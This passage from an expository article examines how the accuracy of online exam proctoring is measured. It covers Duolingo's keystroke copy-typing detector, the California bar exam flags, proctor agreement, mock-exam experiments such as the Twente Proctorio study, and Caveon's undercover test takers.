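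The accuracy figures are uncertain too, because Niu and colleagues relied on proctoring decisions to determine who had copied. If some sessions they counted as clean contained unnoticed copying, the model's correct alerts on those sessions were counted as false positives, and the true false positive rate is below 1 percent. If it were 0.5 percent, precision at a prevalence of 5 percent would be 81 percent, and most of the tension would disappear. But the model may catch fewer than 41 percent of the cheats who leave no trace on video, since the known cheats in the data all had video evidence against them. With a sensitivity of 20 percent and the original false positive rate, precision at the same prevalence would be 51 percent.

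Precision also differs between groups of test takers. Niu and colleagues report that the model correctly left 99.77 percent of clean sessions unflagged in Northern America, 98.51 percent in Southern Asia and 97.21 percent in Eastern Asia. The false positive rates were therefore 0.23, 1.49 and 2.79 percent, so an honest test taker in Eastern Asia was about twelve times as likely to face an alert as one in Northern America, although Niu and colleagues describe the differences between regions as small. If prevalence were 5 percent and the model equally sensitive in both regions, about 90 percent of alerts would be true in Northern America, but only 44 percent in Eastern Asia.

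The rejection rates m and c also average over unlike groups, since Belzak and colleagues found in their fairness study that proctors' decisions varied with the nationalities of both proctor and test taker. A different mix of test takers in July could therefore have changed the overall rejection rate even if every proctor had behaved as before. Readers cannot check this because the published rates for real alerts are not broken down by nationality.

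### The California bar exam of October 2020

The rejection rate does not show whether the test takers behind the rejected alerts cheated. Researchers at Duolingo suspected that rejected alerts were missed cheats. When California's bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, first went online, reviewers rejected nearly all of the alerts, and many observers took this as proof that the test takers were innocent.

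The State Bar of California counted 9,301 examinees, of whom 8,920 took the exam online. ExamSoft's software recorded the online examinees and flagged 3,190 of them, nearly 36 percent, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. Bloomberg Law's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) compares the same 3,190 with all 9,301 examinees, which gives 34 percent, but the first percentage is more accurate because the software monitored only the online examinees.

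State Bar staff reviewed the flagged videos, sent 432 people a notice of a possible violation, and then examined those cases again. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reported that they had affirmed 47 notices by January 8, 2021, with six still pending. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) puts the notices at 429 and the final number of people implicated at 47. By the larger count of notices, the State Bar dropped 2,758 cases without a notice and 385 after one, for a total of 3,143 people, or 98.5 percent of those flagged.

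Before the outcomes were known, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that "the vast majority were not cheating". This is probably correct, given what set off the flags. EFF reported that the software seemed to have flagged many owners of Lenovo laptops because it could not use the built-in microphone. Other examinees received notices because their eyes had been out of the webcam's view. But the 98.5 percent figure does not prove EFF right, because the State Bar did not set out to determine who was innocent.

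Staff affirmed a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar*. This legal standard requires a probability well above 50 percent. Suppose that staff had 100 cases, each with a 60 percent chance that the examinee had cheated. They would have to dismiss all 100, including about 60 in which the examinee had cheated. That may be the right policy when a mistake could end a legal career, but it means that "cleared" examinees were only not proven to have cheated.

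The equation works differently here than for Duolingo. The rejection rate is 98.5 percent, so the ceiling on m is also 98.5 percent, which is too high to be informative. But m now has a floor, because staff upheld only 47 cases. If more than 47 of the flagged people had broken the rules, staff must have released at least the excess.

| Share of flags that were true | People who broke the rules | Released, at least | True alerts rejected (m), at least |
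|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 160 | 113 | 71% |
| 10% | 319 | 272 | 85% |
| 50% | 1,595 | 1,548 | 97% |

If 90 percent of the flags were false, EFF was right about the vast majority of them, but the State Bar also cleared at least 85 percent of the flagged examinees who had broken the rules.

The table counts rule-breakers rather than cheats because the State Bar did. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), the 47 affirmed cases included people who had left the camera's view, had an electronic device nearby, or had food and drink in the exam area. Having food there breaks the rules but does not help anyone answer the questions. Whether an alert is true therefore depends on what it is taken to show. A flag for eyes out of view may be accurate even if the person was not cheating, so the same set of flags can have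 high precision for odd behavior, lower precision for rule-breaking and very low precision for cheating. Duolingo's copy-typing alert is easier to interpret because it concerns one specific kind of misconduct.

Comparing states suggests that much depends on the reviewers. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees, or 0.25 percent, ABA Journal reports. California sent notices to 4.8 percent, about 19 times that share, although ExamSoft supplied the software for the October exams. The gap probably reflects different rules and different ideas of what deserved an investigation, rather than a 19-fold difference in dishonesty. New York did not disclose how many people the software had flagged, so outsiders cannot compare the two states' rejection rates.

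Accounts conflict even on how carefully people in California looked at the flags. A State Bar spokesperson described an initial staff review of the flagged videos, while Erin Joyce, a lawyer for several examinees, said that the State Bar had issued notices without anyone reviewing the files. ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, said that a human proctor also reviews every recording without knowing what the AI found, according to Bloomberg Tax. If so, ExamSoft had two separate judgments of each session. Comparing them would have been more informative than the rejection rate, but the published accounts do not include such a comparison.

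It may no longer be possible to recheck the flags that staff dismissed. In a letter published by Law360, the California Supreme Court supported the State Bar's plan to have ExamSoft destroy examinees' personal data as soon as possible after the exam. The court expected some data on people who received notices to be kept until their cases were resolved. The plan was a sensible way to protect privacy, but if the State Bar carried it out and it covered the videos, the recordings of the 2,758 people whose flags were dismissed without a notice were probably among the first destroyed.

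## When reviewers' own decisions serve as ground truth

Researchers and exam companies that have no better evidence usually treat proctors' verdicts as the truth. For example, Times Higher Education's *Levels of cheating in online exams soaring, say invigilators* (2022) reported that ProctorU, a proctoring company, had recorded "confirmed breaches" in 6.6 percent of 3 million tests in 2021, compared with 0.5 percent before the pandemic. The article presents these figures as rates of cheating, but they are the rates at which ProctorU found clear evidence of a broken rule, which could be another person's presence in the room. They leave out everyone who cheated unnoticed, and they would rise if people cheated more or if the company got better at catching them.

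Proctors' verdicts cause a more serious problem when researchers use them to test a detector. If the detector and a proctor disagree about a session, the researchers count it as the detector's error, even if the proctor was wrong.

### The copy-typing detector and its labels

Niu and colleagues built Duolingo's copy-typing detector for a task in which test takers have 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type an answer. The detector uses the timing of the keystrokes, the position of the cursor, and whether each key added text, deleted it or moved the cursor, but not the words themselves. One part of its neural network picks up short rhythms within words, and another relates distant parts of the answer to each other. The network produces a score for how much the typing resembles copying.

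Niu and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 12,000 positive and 126,000 negative typing samples. The positive samples come from sessions in which proctors had confirmed that the test taker used an outside source, such as text from a chatbot. Confirmation required both a finding by another AI detector and evidence in the video. The negative samples come from certified sessions in which proctors had found no violation and the test taker had no earlier violations. The researchers set aside a fifth of the samples for the final test, about 2,400 positives and 25,200 negatives.

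Duolingo's detector has a reported AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 95.22 percent. The curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100 percent.

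An exam provider must pick out a few copiers from a mostly honest group, which is harder than ordering pairs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector catches a copier only if the copier's score is higher than those of 99 percent of the negatives, and 41.41 percent of the positives scored that high. This measure can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Niu and colleagues also tried LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, and a simpler neural network. LightGBM had the higher AUROC (86.56 against 84.96 percent), but the simple network caught more copiers at a 1 percent false positive rate (15.18 against 12.64 percent).

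### When the labels and the detector share evidence

A detector should be tested against evidence it does not use, and Niu and colleagues partly do this. Their detector has no access to the text, so it can't simply reproduce the output of an AI detector that analyzes the text. Their result is therefore good evidence that copying changes how people type.

The separation is incomplete, though. Proctors can watch the text appear on the screen and may notice that it comes evenly, with few corrections. Duolingo's guidelines in early 2025 listed irregular typing as a sign of copy-typing. If proctors already used this sign in 2024, when Niu and colleagues collected their samples, they labeled some sessions positive partly because of the typing, and the detector was then scored as correct for detecting the same sign. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, and it usually makes a test look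 more accurate than it is.

The AI finding and the video evidence may not be independent either, since Duolingo has its proctors use the software's flags in their review. A proctor who knows that the software has flagged a text as chatbot-written will probably look harder for wandering eyes, and proctors readily accepted the planted alerts about honest sessions. Some of the 12,000 positives may therefore be honest people whose prose resembled a chatbot's. Niu and colleagues cite research by Liang and others in which AI-text detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. Their own detector avoids this bias in its inputs, but the bias could still enter through the labels.

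### Cheats whom the proctors missed

The positives are people whom Duolingo caught, and because an AI finding was required, they probably include disproportionately many who copied from a chatbot rather than from a friend's notes. The detector's sensitivity to copying from notes could be quite different from 41 percent.

People who copied without getting caught are counted as honest, which distorts the false positive rate. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sessions involve copying and that reviewers find 250 of them. If the reviewers' decisions serve as ground truth, the other 9,750 sessions count as clean. A detector that flags 40 percent of the hidden copiers and no honest people would then have 100 correct alerts counted as false alarms. Its false positive rate would appear to be 100 divided by 9,750, or about 1 percent, although the true rate is zero.

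The effect depends on which copiers a detector finds. Each of the three detectors in this table flags 200 of the 500 copiers and nobody else, so they all have a true sensitivity of 40 percent and a true false positive rate of zero.

| Known copiers flagged | Hidden copiers flagged | Measured sensitivity | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 100 of 250 | 100 of 250 | 40% | 1.0% |
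| 50 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 20% | 1.5% |

A researcher with only the measured figures would choose the detector in the top row, which mostly finds people the reviewers catch anyway. The detector in the bottom row would help the reviewers most, but it scores worst on both measures.

A small amount of hidden copying could account for all of the Duolingo detector's apparent false positives. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector flagged about 252 of the 25,200 negatives in the final test. If about 610 of those negatives (2.4 percent) were actually copiers, and the detector caught 41 percent of them, then all 252 "false positives" were correct. This is an extreme case, since some honest people surely type like copiers, and Niu and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding people with earlier violations. But nobody could tell from the published scores whether it had happened, because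 correcting the AUROC for this much hidden copying would raise it only from 95.2 to about 96.3 percent.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison of regions, in which the false positive rate was 2.79 percent in Eastern Asia and 0.23 percent in Northern America. Hidden copying in about 7 percent of the Eastern Asian sessions and 0.6 percent of the Northern American ones would produce these rates without a single false alert. A detector that misreads the typing of honest people used to another writing system could also produce them. These explanations have opposite implications for fairness, and we cannot tell from the labels which is correct. Niu and colleagues filtered the sessions in this comparison "to reduce data contamination", but do not explain how.

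### A stand-in for cheating rings

Niu and colleagues also studied cheating rings, in which a helper completes the test for many customers, for example through remote-control software that the webcam doesn't show. They try to find these helpers with a model that matches typing and mouse movements across sessions. Ground truth about such rings is scarce, according to the paper, so they used ordinary certified sessions instead. A positive pair was two sessions by the same test taker, and a negative pair was two sessions by different test takers with the same type of equipment or from the same region. In a test with 3,051 pairs of each kind, the model recognized 89 percent of the positive pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

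This workaround is sensible because it is easier to show that two sessions belong to the same person than to show that someone copied. But it measures how well the model recognizes people who have no reason to disguise themselves. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a helper might deliberately vary their typing. Undetected rings could also make these labels wrong. If one helper took the test for two customers and Duolingo certified both results, the study would treat the sessions as the work of different people, and a correct match would count as a false positive.

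### Why agreement between proctors is not accuracy

A company that doubts its proctors' verdicts can check whether different proctors reach the same ones. In *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High‐Stakes Assessments*, Belzak, Lockwood and Attali measure how much proctors' decisions about the same behavior differ. Duolingo's summary of the research reports that variability in decisions about test takers looking away fell by more than half on one measure. It concludes that reducing variability makes honest test takers more likely to get a certified score and dishonest ones less likely.

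That conclusion holds only if the proctors agreed on the right answers. Suppose two proctors review the 10,000 sessions in the example, and both find the 250 visible copiers but miss the 250 hidden ones. They agree about every session even though each misses half of the copiers.

Both retraining outliers and introducing automated tools could have this effect. An outlier may be too strict or more observant than everyone else, and retraining produces agreement either way. Automated tools give all proctors the same hint, which helps when it is right but misleads all of them when it is wrong. Proctors can also share a bias, such as the leniency toward test takers of similar nationality to their own that Belzak and colleagues found in their fairness study. Proctors from one region could therefore agree with each other and still be unfair.

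High agreement is also easy to achieve when violations are rare. If two proctors each flagged 2.5 percent of sessions at random, they would agree on about 95 percent of sessions, and in nearly all of those they would agree that the test taker had done nothing wrong.

Disagreement is more informative, because if one proctor concludes that a test taker copied and another concludes the opposite, one of them must be wrong. Two proctors who disagree about 10 percent of sessions therefore have an average error rate of at least 5 percent. TOEFL Resources reports that about 90 percent of Duolingo tests have only one proctor reviewing them. If so, most Duolingo sessions can't be checked this way. Statistical models that estimate the errors of several fallible reviewers also generally need more than one judgment per session.

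Belzak and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tweissi and others to support the claim that human review of AI alerts can reduce false positives. The claim is plausible, but it becomes true by definition in any study that uses the reviewers' own verdicts as ground truth, because every alert they reject counts as a false positive and every alert they accept counts as correct.

### An alert score as a measure of cheating

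Some researchers use the software's output, without any reviewers, as their measure of cheating. Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, analyzed 8,465 online exams in introductory accounting at an American university. Proctorio, a proctoring program, had given each exam a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Some exams began with a statement about the penalties for cheating, and asked students to confirm that they understood it and would not cheat. The average score was 24.99 with the statement and 27.23 without it (p < .01). Ariail and colleagues conclude that the statement reduced cheating, that older students and students in fully online courses cheat more, and that cheating peaks in final exams.

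Ariail and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not measure verified cheating. An instructor who reviewed one high score found that the student had stepped out of view to deal with a noisy pet dog. They consider such events too rare to bias the scores much, and they are probably right about interruptions of this kind. If these are equally common in both groups, they make the averages less precise but don't create a difference between the groups.

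The comparison fails when innocent behavior differs between the groups. An honest student who has just read about a possible suspension may keep looking at the screen to avoid suspicion. Honest students may look away more during a difficult final exam because they have more to think about. Older students are more likely to have children who walk into the room.

The published averages could arise whether the statement prevents most cheating or none, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a statement, 10 percent of students cheat and have an average score of 60, while honest students average 23.6. The overall average is then 27.2, as in the study. It would fall to 25.0 if the statement reduced the share of cheats to about 4 percent. It would fall by the same amount if just as many students cheated but the honest ones behaved a little more carefully, lowering their average by 2.5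 points.

The effect of the statement remained significant after Ariail and colleagues controlled for the instructor, the year and the type of course. These controls make it less likely that the groups differed for an unrelated reason, but they cannot show whether students cheated less or only behaved more carefully. Proctorio had kept recordings, so instructors could have reviewed a random sample from both groups without knowing which students had seen the statement. They would have missed some cheating, but they could have excluded alerts caused by dogs.

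### Calibration scores and training data

Duolingo's proctors accepted half of the planted alerts in winter despite scoring above 90 percent on accuracy checks, which raises a question about how Duolingo measures them. Ortmann Lee's talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (2026) gives the 90 percent figure but does not say what it is measured against.

The ground truth may be the judgment of more senior colleagues. Measurement Inc., which scores essays, describes mixing essays that experts have already scored into raters' ordinary work. A rater's accuracy is how closely their scores match the experts'. This makes sense for essays, because a correct score is more or less the score a competent reader would give. But whether someone copied is a fact, and experts can be wrong about it. If Duolingo calibrates its proctors this way, a proctor who misses the same cheats as the experts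 is still rated as accurate.

A proctor could score above 90 percent by accepting AI alerts uncritically, even if every answer in the calibration set were correct. If the set contains 100 sessions and the software is right about 92 of them, a proctor who always follows the software scores 92 percent and accepts every false alert. The planted alerts tested proctors only on sessions where following the software was a mistake, so a much lower score there is not surprising.

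Ortmann Lee also warns that careless approvals can damage the next version of a model. If reviewers approve alerts without thinking and the company records each approval as the truth, the new model trains on the old one's mistakes. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 60 are true, and reviewers accept all the true ones and half of the false ones. The company then has 80 "confirmed" cases, including 20 honest people. Its records show a precision of 80 percent when the true figure is 60, and a model trained on them will learn to flag people who type like those 20.

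She describes this as a general danger and does not say that Duolingo has trained its copy-typing detector this way. Niu and colleagues required both an AI finding and video evidence for positives, which offers some protection against it. Negatives needed only a proctor's decision that the session was clean and a test taker with no earlier violations.

Rejections can also give a model misleading data. Ortmann Lee gives an example from Duolingo's headphone detector. The company used to ask proctors one yes-or-no question: whether to flag the headphones. If the object was a hearing aid, the proctor answered no to avoid penalizing the test taker, even though the software had correctly detected something in the person's ear. She recommends asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether there was a violation.

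Splitting the question works for hearing aids because the proctor can see them. It helps less with copy-typing, where a proctor who sees nothing suspicious may not know whether the detector was right. Under the revised guidelines, the proctor rejects the alert in this case, which means only that the proctor found no evidence. If Duolingo then certified the session and used it as an example of honest typing, a wrongful rejection would train the next detector to miss the same kind of cheating.

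## Staged misconduct in mock exams

To avoid relying on proctors' verdicts, researchers can decide in advance who will cheat. They recruit volunteers for a mock exam, privately tell some to break the rules and the rest to work honestly, and pass the recordings to software or reviewers without revealing who was told to cheat. A volunteer who cheats as instructed is a known positive, and one who works honestly is a known negative. Unlike an exam provider, these researchers can count the cheaters who raised no alert and the honest people whom a reviewer wrongly accused.

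Researchers who stage misconduct in a mock exam choose the share of cheats themselves, so they can't use it to learn how common cheating is in real exams or how precise the alerts would be there. Sensitivity is measured only among cheats and the false positive rate only among honest test takers, so both would carry over to an exam with far fewer cheats if the volunteers behaved like real test takers.

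### The Twente experiment

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of Proctorio in a mock exam at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The experiment took place during the pandemic, so its results apply to the software of that time. Ariail and colleagues later used Proctorio's suspicion scores as a measure of cheating.

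The participants were 30 volunteers from the university's 720 bachelor's students in computer science. The university paid them as teaching assistants, and their marks did not count. The test resembled one they had all taken before. Bergmans and colleagues asked six volunteers to cheat, five to act nervously by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, and the other 19 to behave as they would in a real exam. Some of the six cheaters had offered to take the role, and the researchers drew only the others at random, although they call the study a randomized trial.

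The cheaters chose their own methods and could discuss them with each other. The researchers asked them to focus on technical methods because an earlier informal test had suggested that Proctorio would miss traditional ones, such as cheat sheets. Two students got help through audio calls, three looked up answers online, and one used paper notes and a phone.

Proctorio bases its scores on noise, head and eye movements, copying and pasting, and similar measures. By default, it rates a score of 60 or more out of 100 as high. No session reached 60, and the highest score, 51, belonged to an honest student with no special instructions. Six staff members, who did not know the students' roles, then reviewed the recordings, one reviewer per student. They identified one cheating student and wrongly suspected one honest student, who was among the five acting nervously.

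| | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats whom Proctorio rated high | 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |
| Cheats whom reviewers caught | 1 of 6 | 0.4% to 64% |
| Honest students whom Proctorio rated high | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |
| Honest students whom reviewers suspected | 1 of 24 | 0.1% to 21% |

### How much six cheats can show

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that Proctorio's sensitivity is "very close to zero". The intervals in the table, which are not in their paper, show that six cheats are too few to support this. Software that catches a share p of all cheats misses six in a row with probability (1 − p)⁶. This falls to 2.5 percent when p is about 46 percent, the upper end of the interval. Software that catches 30 percent of cheats would still miss all six about 12 percent of the time.

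The experiment therefore makes a sensitivity above 46 percent unlikely, and even 46 percent would be too low for a university that wants to catch most cheats. Elsewhere in the paper, Bergmans and colleagues call the sensitivity "unacceptably low", a description the data support much better than "very close to zero".

Even an upper limit of 46 percent may be too low, because the calculation treats the six cheats as independent trials. They had discussed their plans, and three of them used much the same method. Software that missed one of those three would probably miss the other two. If the six amounted to only three independent trials, the upper limit would be 71 percent.

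The result also depends on the threshold. Proctorio's default settings rate scores from 36 to 59 as medium. Some students had to restart the test and so had more than one score. Using each student's highest score, three of the six cheats and six of the 24 honest students were in this band. A university that investigated everyone with a medium score would have a sensitivity of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 25 percent. The AUROC for the same scores is about 59 percent, and with six cheats the difference from guessing could easily be chance.

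Bergmans and colleagues also considered Eindhoven University of Technology's recommendation that staff always review the 20% of students with the highest scores. Only one of the six cheaters was in that group. A random 20% of the students would have included 1.2 cheaters on average, so the software did no better than random selection in this small sample.

The researchers then tried to improve the result by changing Proctorio's settings. They created two stricter profiles, one with more weight on sound and one with more weight on keystrokes and copying, and chose the settings to pick out the students they knew had cheated and not the honest ones. Under either profile, three of the six cheats scored 60 or more, but so did three honest students. Even these figures overstate how well the software works, because the researchers chose and tested the settings on the same 30 people, and the settings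 may fail on other students.

Finally, the researchers tried to design a separate profile for each of the six cheating students. For three of them, they found no combination of settings that would put the student in the top fifth. This is stronger evidence against the software than the zero in the table, because the researchers knew who had cheated and could adjust the settings freely.

### Reviewers who followed the software

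The reviewers did not know which students had cheated, but they knew Proctorio's results. Its score determined how much of each recording they were supposed to watch, and its markings showed them where to look. The counts below again use each student's highest score.

| Proctorio score | What reviewers were to watch | Cheats caught | Honest students suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | The whole recording | 1 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
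| 21 to 30 | The moments Proctorio had marked | 0 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 or less | A spot check | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

Under these rules, half of the students who cheated never got a full review. The two students whom reviewers accused, one rightly and one wrongly, had the third-highest and second-highest scores in the class, respectively. Even the full reviews may have been incomplete, because the reviewers reported that watching an entire recording was so boring that they all switched to clicking on the highlights. The figure of one in six therefore measures how reviewers did when they followed weak software. A careful person who watched everything might have caught more, although some of the cheating may have left no trace in the recording.

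The experiment cannot show how often reviewers reject true alerts, because Proctorio gave none of the cheats a high score and so there were no true alerts to reject. If a medium score also counts as an alert, there were three true alerts, and the reviewers wrongly rejected two. With only three cases, the exact confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from 9 to 99 percent.

### Typing on instruction

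Copy-typing is easier to stage than most cheating, because researchers can give people a text and ask them to type it. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, recruited 69 university students in Korea. Each student answered six questions in their own words, six by paraphrasing an answer from ChatGPT, and six by retyping ChatGPT's answer word for word. A researcher in the room checked the work after each stage, and the study's website stored ChatGPT's answer with the student's. The researchers could therefore confirm that students had retyped the answers they were told to retype, which makes the study's labels unusually reliable.

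The researchers trained several models on keystroke timings from 70 percent of the students and tested them on the other students. The most accurate model recognized all of the retyped work, 83 percent of the paraphrased work and 95 percent of the students' own writing. But each test group had only about 21 people, and the exact 95 percent confidence interval for 21 successes out of 21 is 84 to 100 percent.

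The model also misclassified about 3 percent of the students' own writing as retyping. In the earlier example with 10,000 sessions and a prevalence of 1 percent, that would produce about 280 false alerts. Even if the model flagged all 100 copiers, only about a quarter of its alerts would be true.

Accuracy fell more when the models were tested on new tasks than on new people. When Roh and colleagues trained the models on the three easier questions and tested them on the three harder ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell from about 90 percent to below 72 percent. Models that used pauses, bursts of typing and deletions instead of the timing of individual keys were still 81 to 87 percent accurate. An exam provider that regularly changes its questions should expect accuracy closer to these lower figures.

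Roh and colleagues also asked 18 fluent Korean speakers to sort the finished texts into the same three groups. The judges correctly identified 69 percent of the original texts, 42 percent of the paraphrased ones and 49 percent of the retyped ones, where guessing would give 33 percent. Much of the confusion was between paraphrasing and retyping, which matters little if both are forbidden. The judges mistook only 20 percent of the paraphrased texts for original work, but they would have accused 31 percent of the honest writers. Their task was harder than a proctor's in one respect, because they saw no recording. The study provides known copiers, but it doesn't measure wrongful rejection because the judges had no alerts to accept or reject.

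Earlier studies of English writing also reported high accuracy, which sometimes fell when conditions changed. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, compared authentic essays with transcribed ones. Roh and colleagues report that the detector in that study was 99 percent accurate. Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, had 40 students write first unaided and then with AI tools. Their model was 75 to 86 percent accurate under familiar conditions, but 52 to 81 percent accurate when the people, keyboards, topics or data sets were new.

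Mehta, Kumar and colleagues extended that study with 90 more participants, who paraphrased ChatGPT's answers (*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, 2025, revised April 2026). They report F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity. Their best models scored about 97 on people who were not in the training data, but only about 72 when the researchers trained them on two older data sets and tested them on the AI-assisted writing. That is only slightly above the 67 that a detector would score by flagging every sample if half of the samples were copied, and Mehta and colleagues note that their models tended to favor a single answer in such tests.

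The drop is understandable, because people in the older data sets had copied different material. In one, they retyped texts they had written themselves, and in the other, they retyped parts of a speech by Steve Jobs. The researchers knew that these people were copying, but retyping one's own restaurant review may not look much like copying a chatbot's answer to an exam question.

In the studies by Kundu and colleagues and by Mehta and colleagues, participants always wrote unaided in the first session and with AI in the second, so a model could partly be detecting practice or boredom instead of copying. Having half of the participants start with the AI session would have avoided this problem.

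### Simulated typists and labeled images

Researchers can be most certain which exams involve misconduct when they simulate the test takers. *Behavioral Biometrics for Remote Exam Integrity* (Dillon and De Marsico, 2025) simulated three typists, with no human participants, and tested whether software would detect one of them taking over another's exam after three minutes. The study therefore covered impersonation but not copy-typing. Two of the three detection methods each caught five of the six possible takeovers, and the third caught four. Combined, the methods caught all six, with no false alarms in the three honest exams.

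Dillon and De Marsico chose their thresholds after seeing these results, which partly explains the perfect separation. They also made the simulated typists easy to tell apart, with speeds of about 42, 58 and 79 words per minute. An exact confidence interval would not help, because it describes the uncertainty from drawing a small sample from a population, and these typists were not drawn from one. The study shows that the method can work if people type as the simulation assumes. Dillon and De Marsico call their work preliminary and say it needs testing on real typing.

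Image collections often rely on acted cheating too. In *A Two-Stage, Object-Centric Deep Learning Framework for Robust Exam Cheating Detection*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) criticize earlier data sets for having few actors and a narrow, "frequently staged" range of cheating. They combined ten public image collections, which mostly show exam rooms rather than people at home. Their model recognized 1,672 of 1,838 cheating images (91 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the images without cheating.

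These labels are weaker than assigned roles because they describe only what an image seems to show. Le and colleagues turned labels such as "phone" and "cheating-paper" into "cheating", and "normal" and "person" into "not cheating", so somebody who cheats without a visible phone or paper may count as honest. Le and colleagues also split the images between training and testing at random instead of by person. Nearly identical pictures of the same actor could end up in both sets, and the model could score well by recognizing the actor or the room. They warn of this danger when they discuss earlier data sets.

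### Whether instructed cheats resemble real ones

The volunteers in all these studies had nothing to lose, so they may not have behaved like real cheats. This could make staged cheating either harder or easier to detect than real cheating. Bergmans and colleagues suspect that their cheats were less stressed than students in a real exam, and therefore harder to catch. But high stakes also give real cheats a reason to prepare carefully. The Korean students had no need to hide anything, since the researchers let them have ChatGPT's answer on the screen in front of them. None of these studies compares instructed cheats with real ones, so the size of the difference is unknown.

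How well students know the subject also affects how easily their cheating is detected. The Twente students had already taken the course and could probably answer some questions without help. A student who has learned nothing has to cheat on almost every question, which gives software and reviewers more chances to notice.

The honest volunteers raise a similar but less discussed problem. A student whose mark does not count has little reason to fidget, so the false positive rate may be lower in a mock exam than in a real one. Asking five students to act nervously was a sensible attempt to correct this, but people may exaggerate, and acted nervousness may not look like real nervousness.

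The mix of cheating methods can distort the results even if every volunteer behaves naturally. Bergmans and colleagues point out that some kinds of cheating, such as sitting next to a friend and working together openly, are so easy to detect that nobody in their experiment tried them. Suppose that software catches 80 percent of students who have a helper in the room and none who use technical methods. Its sensitivity is 72 percent in an exam where nine out of ten cheats have a helper and the rest use technical methods, but zero in a mock exam where they all use technical methods. A university that sees only the mock exam result will wrongly think the software is useless.

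When researchers stage the misconduct, they know who cheated, which they rarely do in a real exam. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026), for example, studied 52 first-year students in Türkiye who took a real final exam in a computer laboratory. The researchers used logs of the students' behavior in the exam to label them by their risk of AI-assisted cheating, then tried to predict these labels from coursework earlier in the semester. They state that the label is "not a measure of confirmed misconduct". The setting is realistic, but a model could predict every label correctly and still be wrong about who cheated.

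Reliable labels can also come from software logs, without assigning anyone a role. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) uses records from writing and programming tools that logged which contributions came from an AI system, so the records show when a person accepted AI text. But the people in these records were using the AI openly rather than cheating, and the researchers had to simulate the case that would matter most in an exam, in which someone leaves the whole task to the AI.

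The objection that mock exams are unrealistic weakens evidence that software catches cheating more than evidence that it misses cheating. If software misses a technical method in a mock exam, it will probably also miss a real cheat who uses that method, unless the cheat's nerves show. The Twente experiment is therefore decent evidence of a gap in Proctorio's defenses at the time, though it does not show how many real cheats used that gap. The near-perfect detection of retyping in the Korean study is less reassuring, because a real copier may try to disguise the typing, and no one in that study had a reason to.

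The reviewers' situation was artificial too. At Twente, they sorted the students into ordinary, nervous and cheating ones, so they knew there were cheats to find. A proctor who has seen a hundred honest sessions in a row may be less watchful or rely more on the software. The reviewers have to believe they are doing their ordinary work, so more realistic instructions for the volunteers would not solve this problem. Researchers can solve it by sending undercover test takers into live exams.

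## Staged misconduct in live exams

An undercover test taker registers for a real exam and breaks certain rules as instructed. As in a mock exam, the researchers know what the test taker did. But the proctors don't know that misconduct has been staged, so they watch as closely as they usually do.

Undercover test takers know whether a proctor confronted them and whether they received a score. If the exam uses AI alerts, however, those who cheat and still receive a valid score can't tell whether the software raised no alert or a proctor rejected one. Only the exam provider can tell, so measuring wrongful rejections this way requires the provider's records.

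### Caveon's undercover test takers

Caveon, an exam security company in Utah, sends what it calls secret shoppers into professional licensing and certification exams at the request of the organizations that run the exams. Foster's *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam* describes how the shoppers book a real exam slot, go through the normal check-in, attempt simple violations such as using a phone or reading notes, and record whether the proctor reacts.

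Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), a press release from March, reports on a study of more than 100 exam administrations. The secret shoppers completed over 90 percent of their scripted violations without detection. Proctors who noticed something mostly gave a warning and let the exam continue. The press release describes the study as recently completed, but Kim, in *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release*, gives the same percentages and says that Caveon presented them at a conference in 2024.

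| | Test centers | Remote exams |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 97% brought notes or other banned items in, and all of those used them without being stopped | 91% kept notes within reach and used them unnoticed |
| Phone in the room | 52% | 100% |
| Photographs of exam questions | 85% of those with a phone took some, and 18% were caught afterwards | Just over half used the phone, and 96% of those took photographs undetected |
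| Another person in the room | No figure | 60% finished the exam this way |
| Leaving the camera's view | No figure | 31% did so and returned without challenge |

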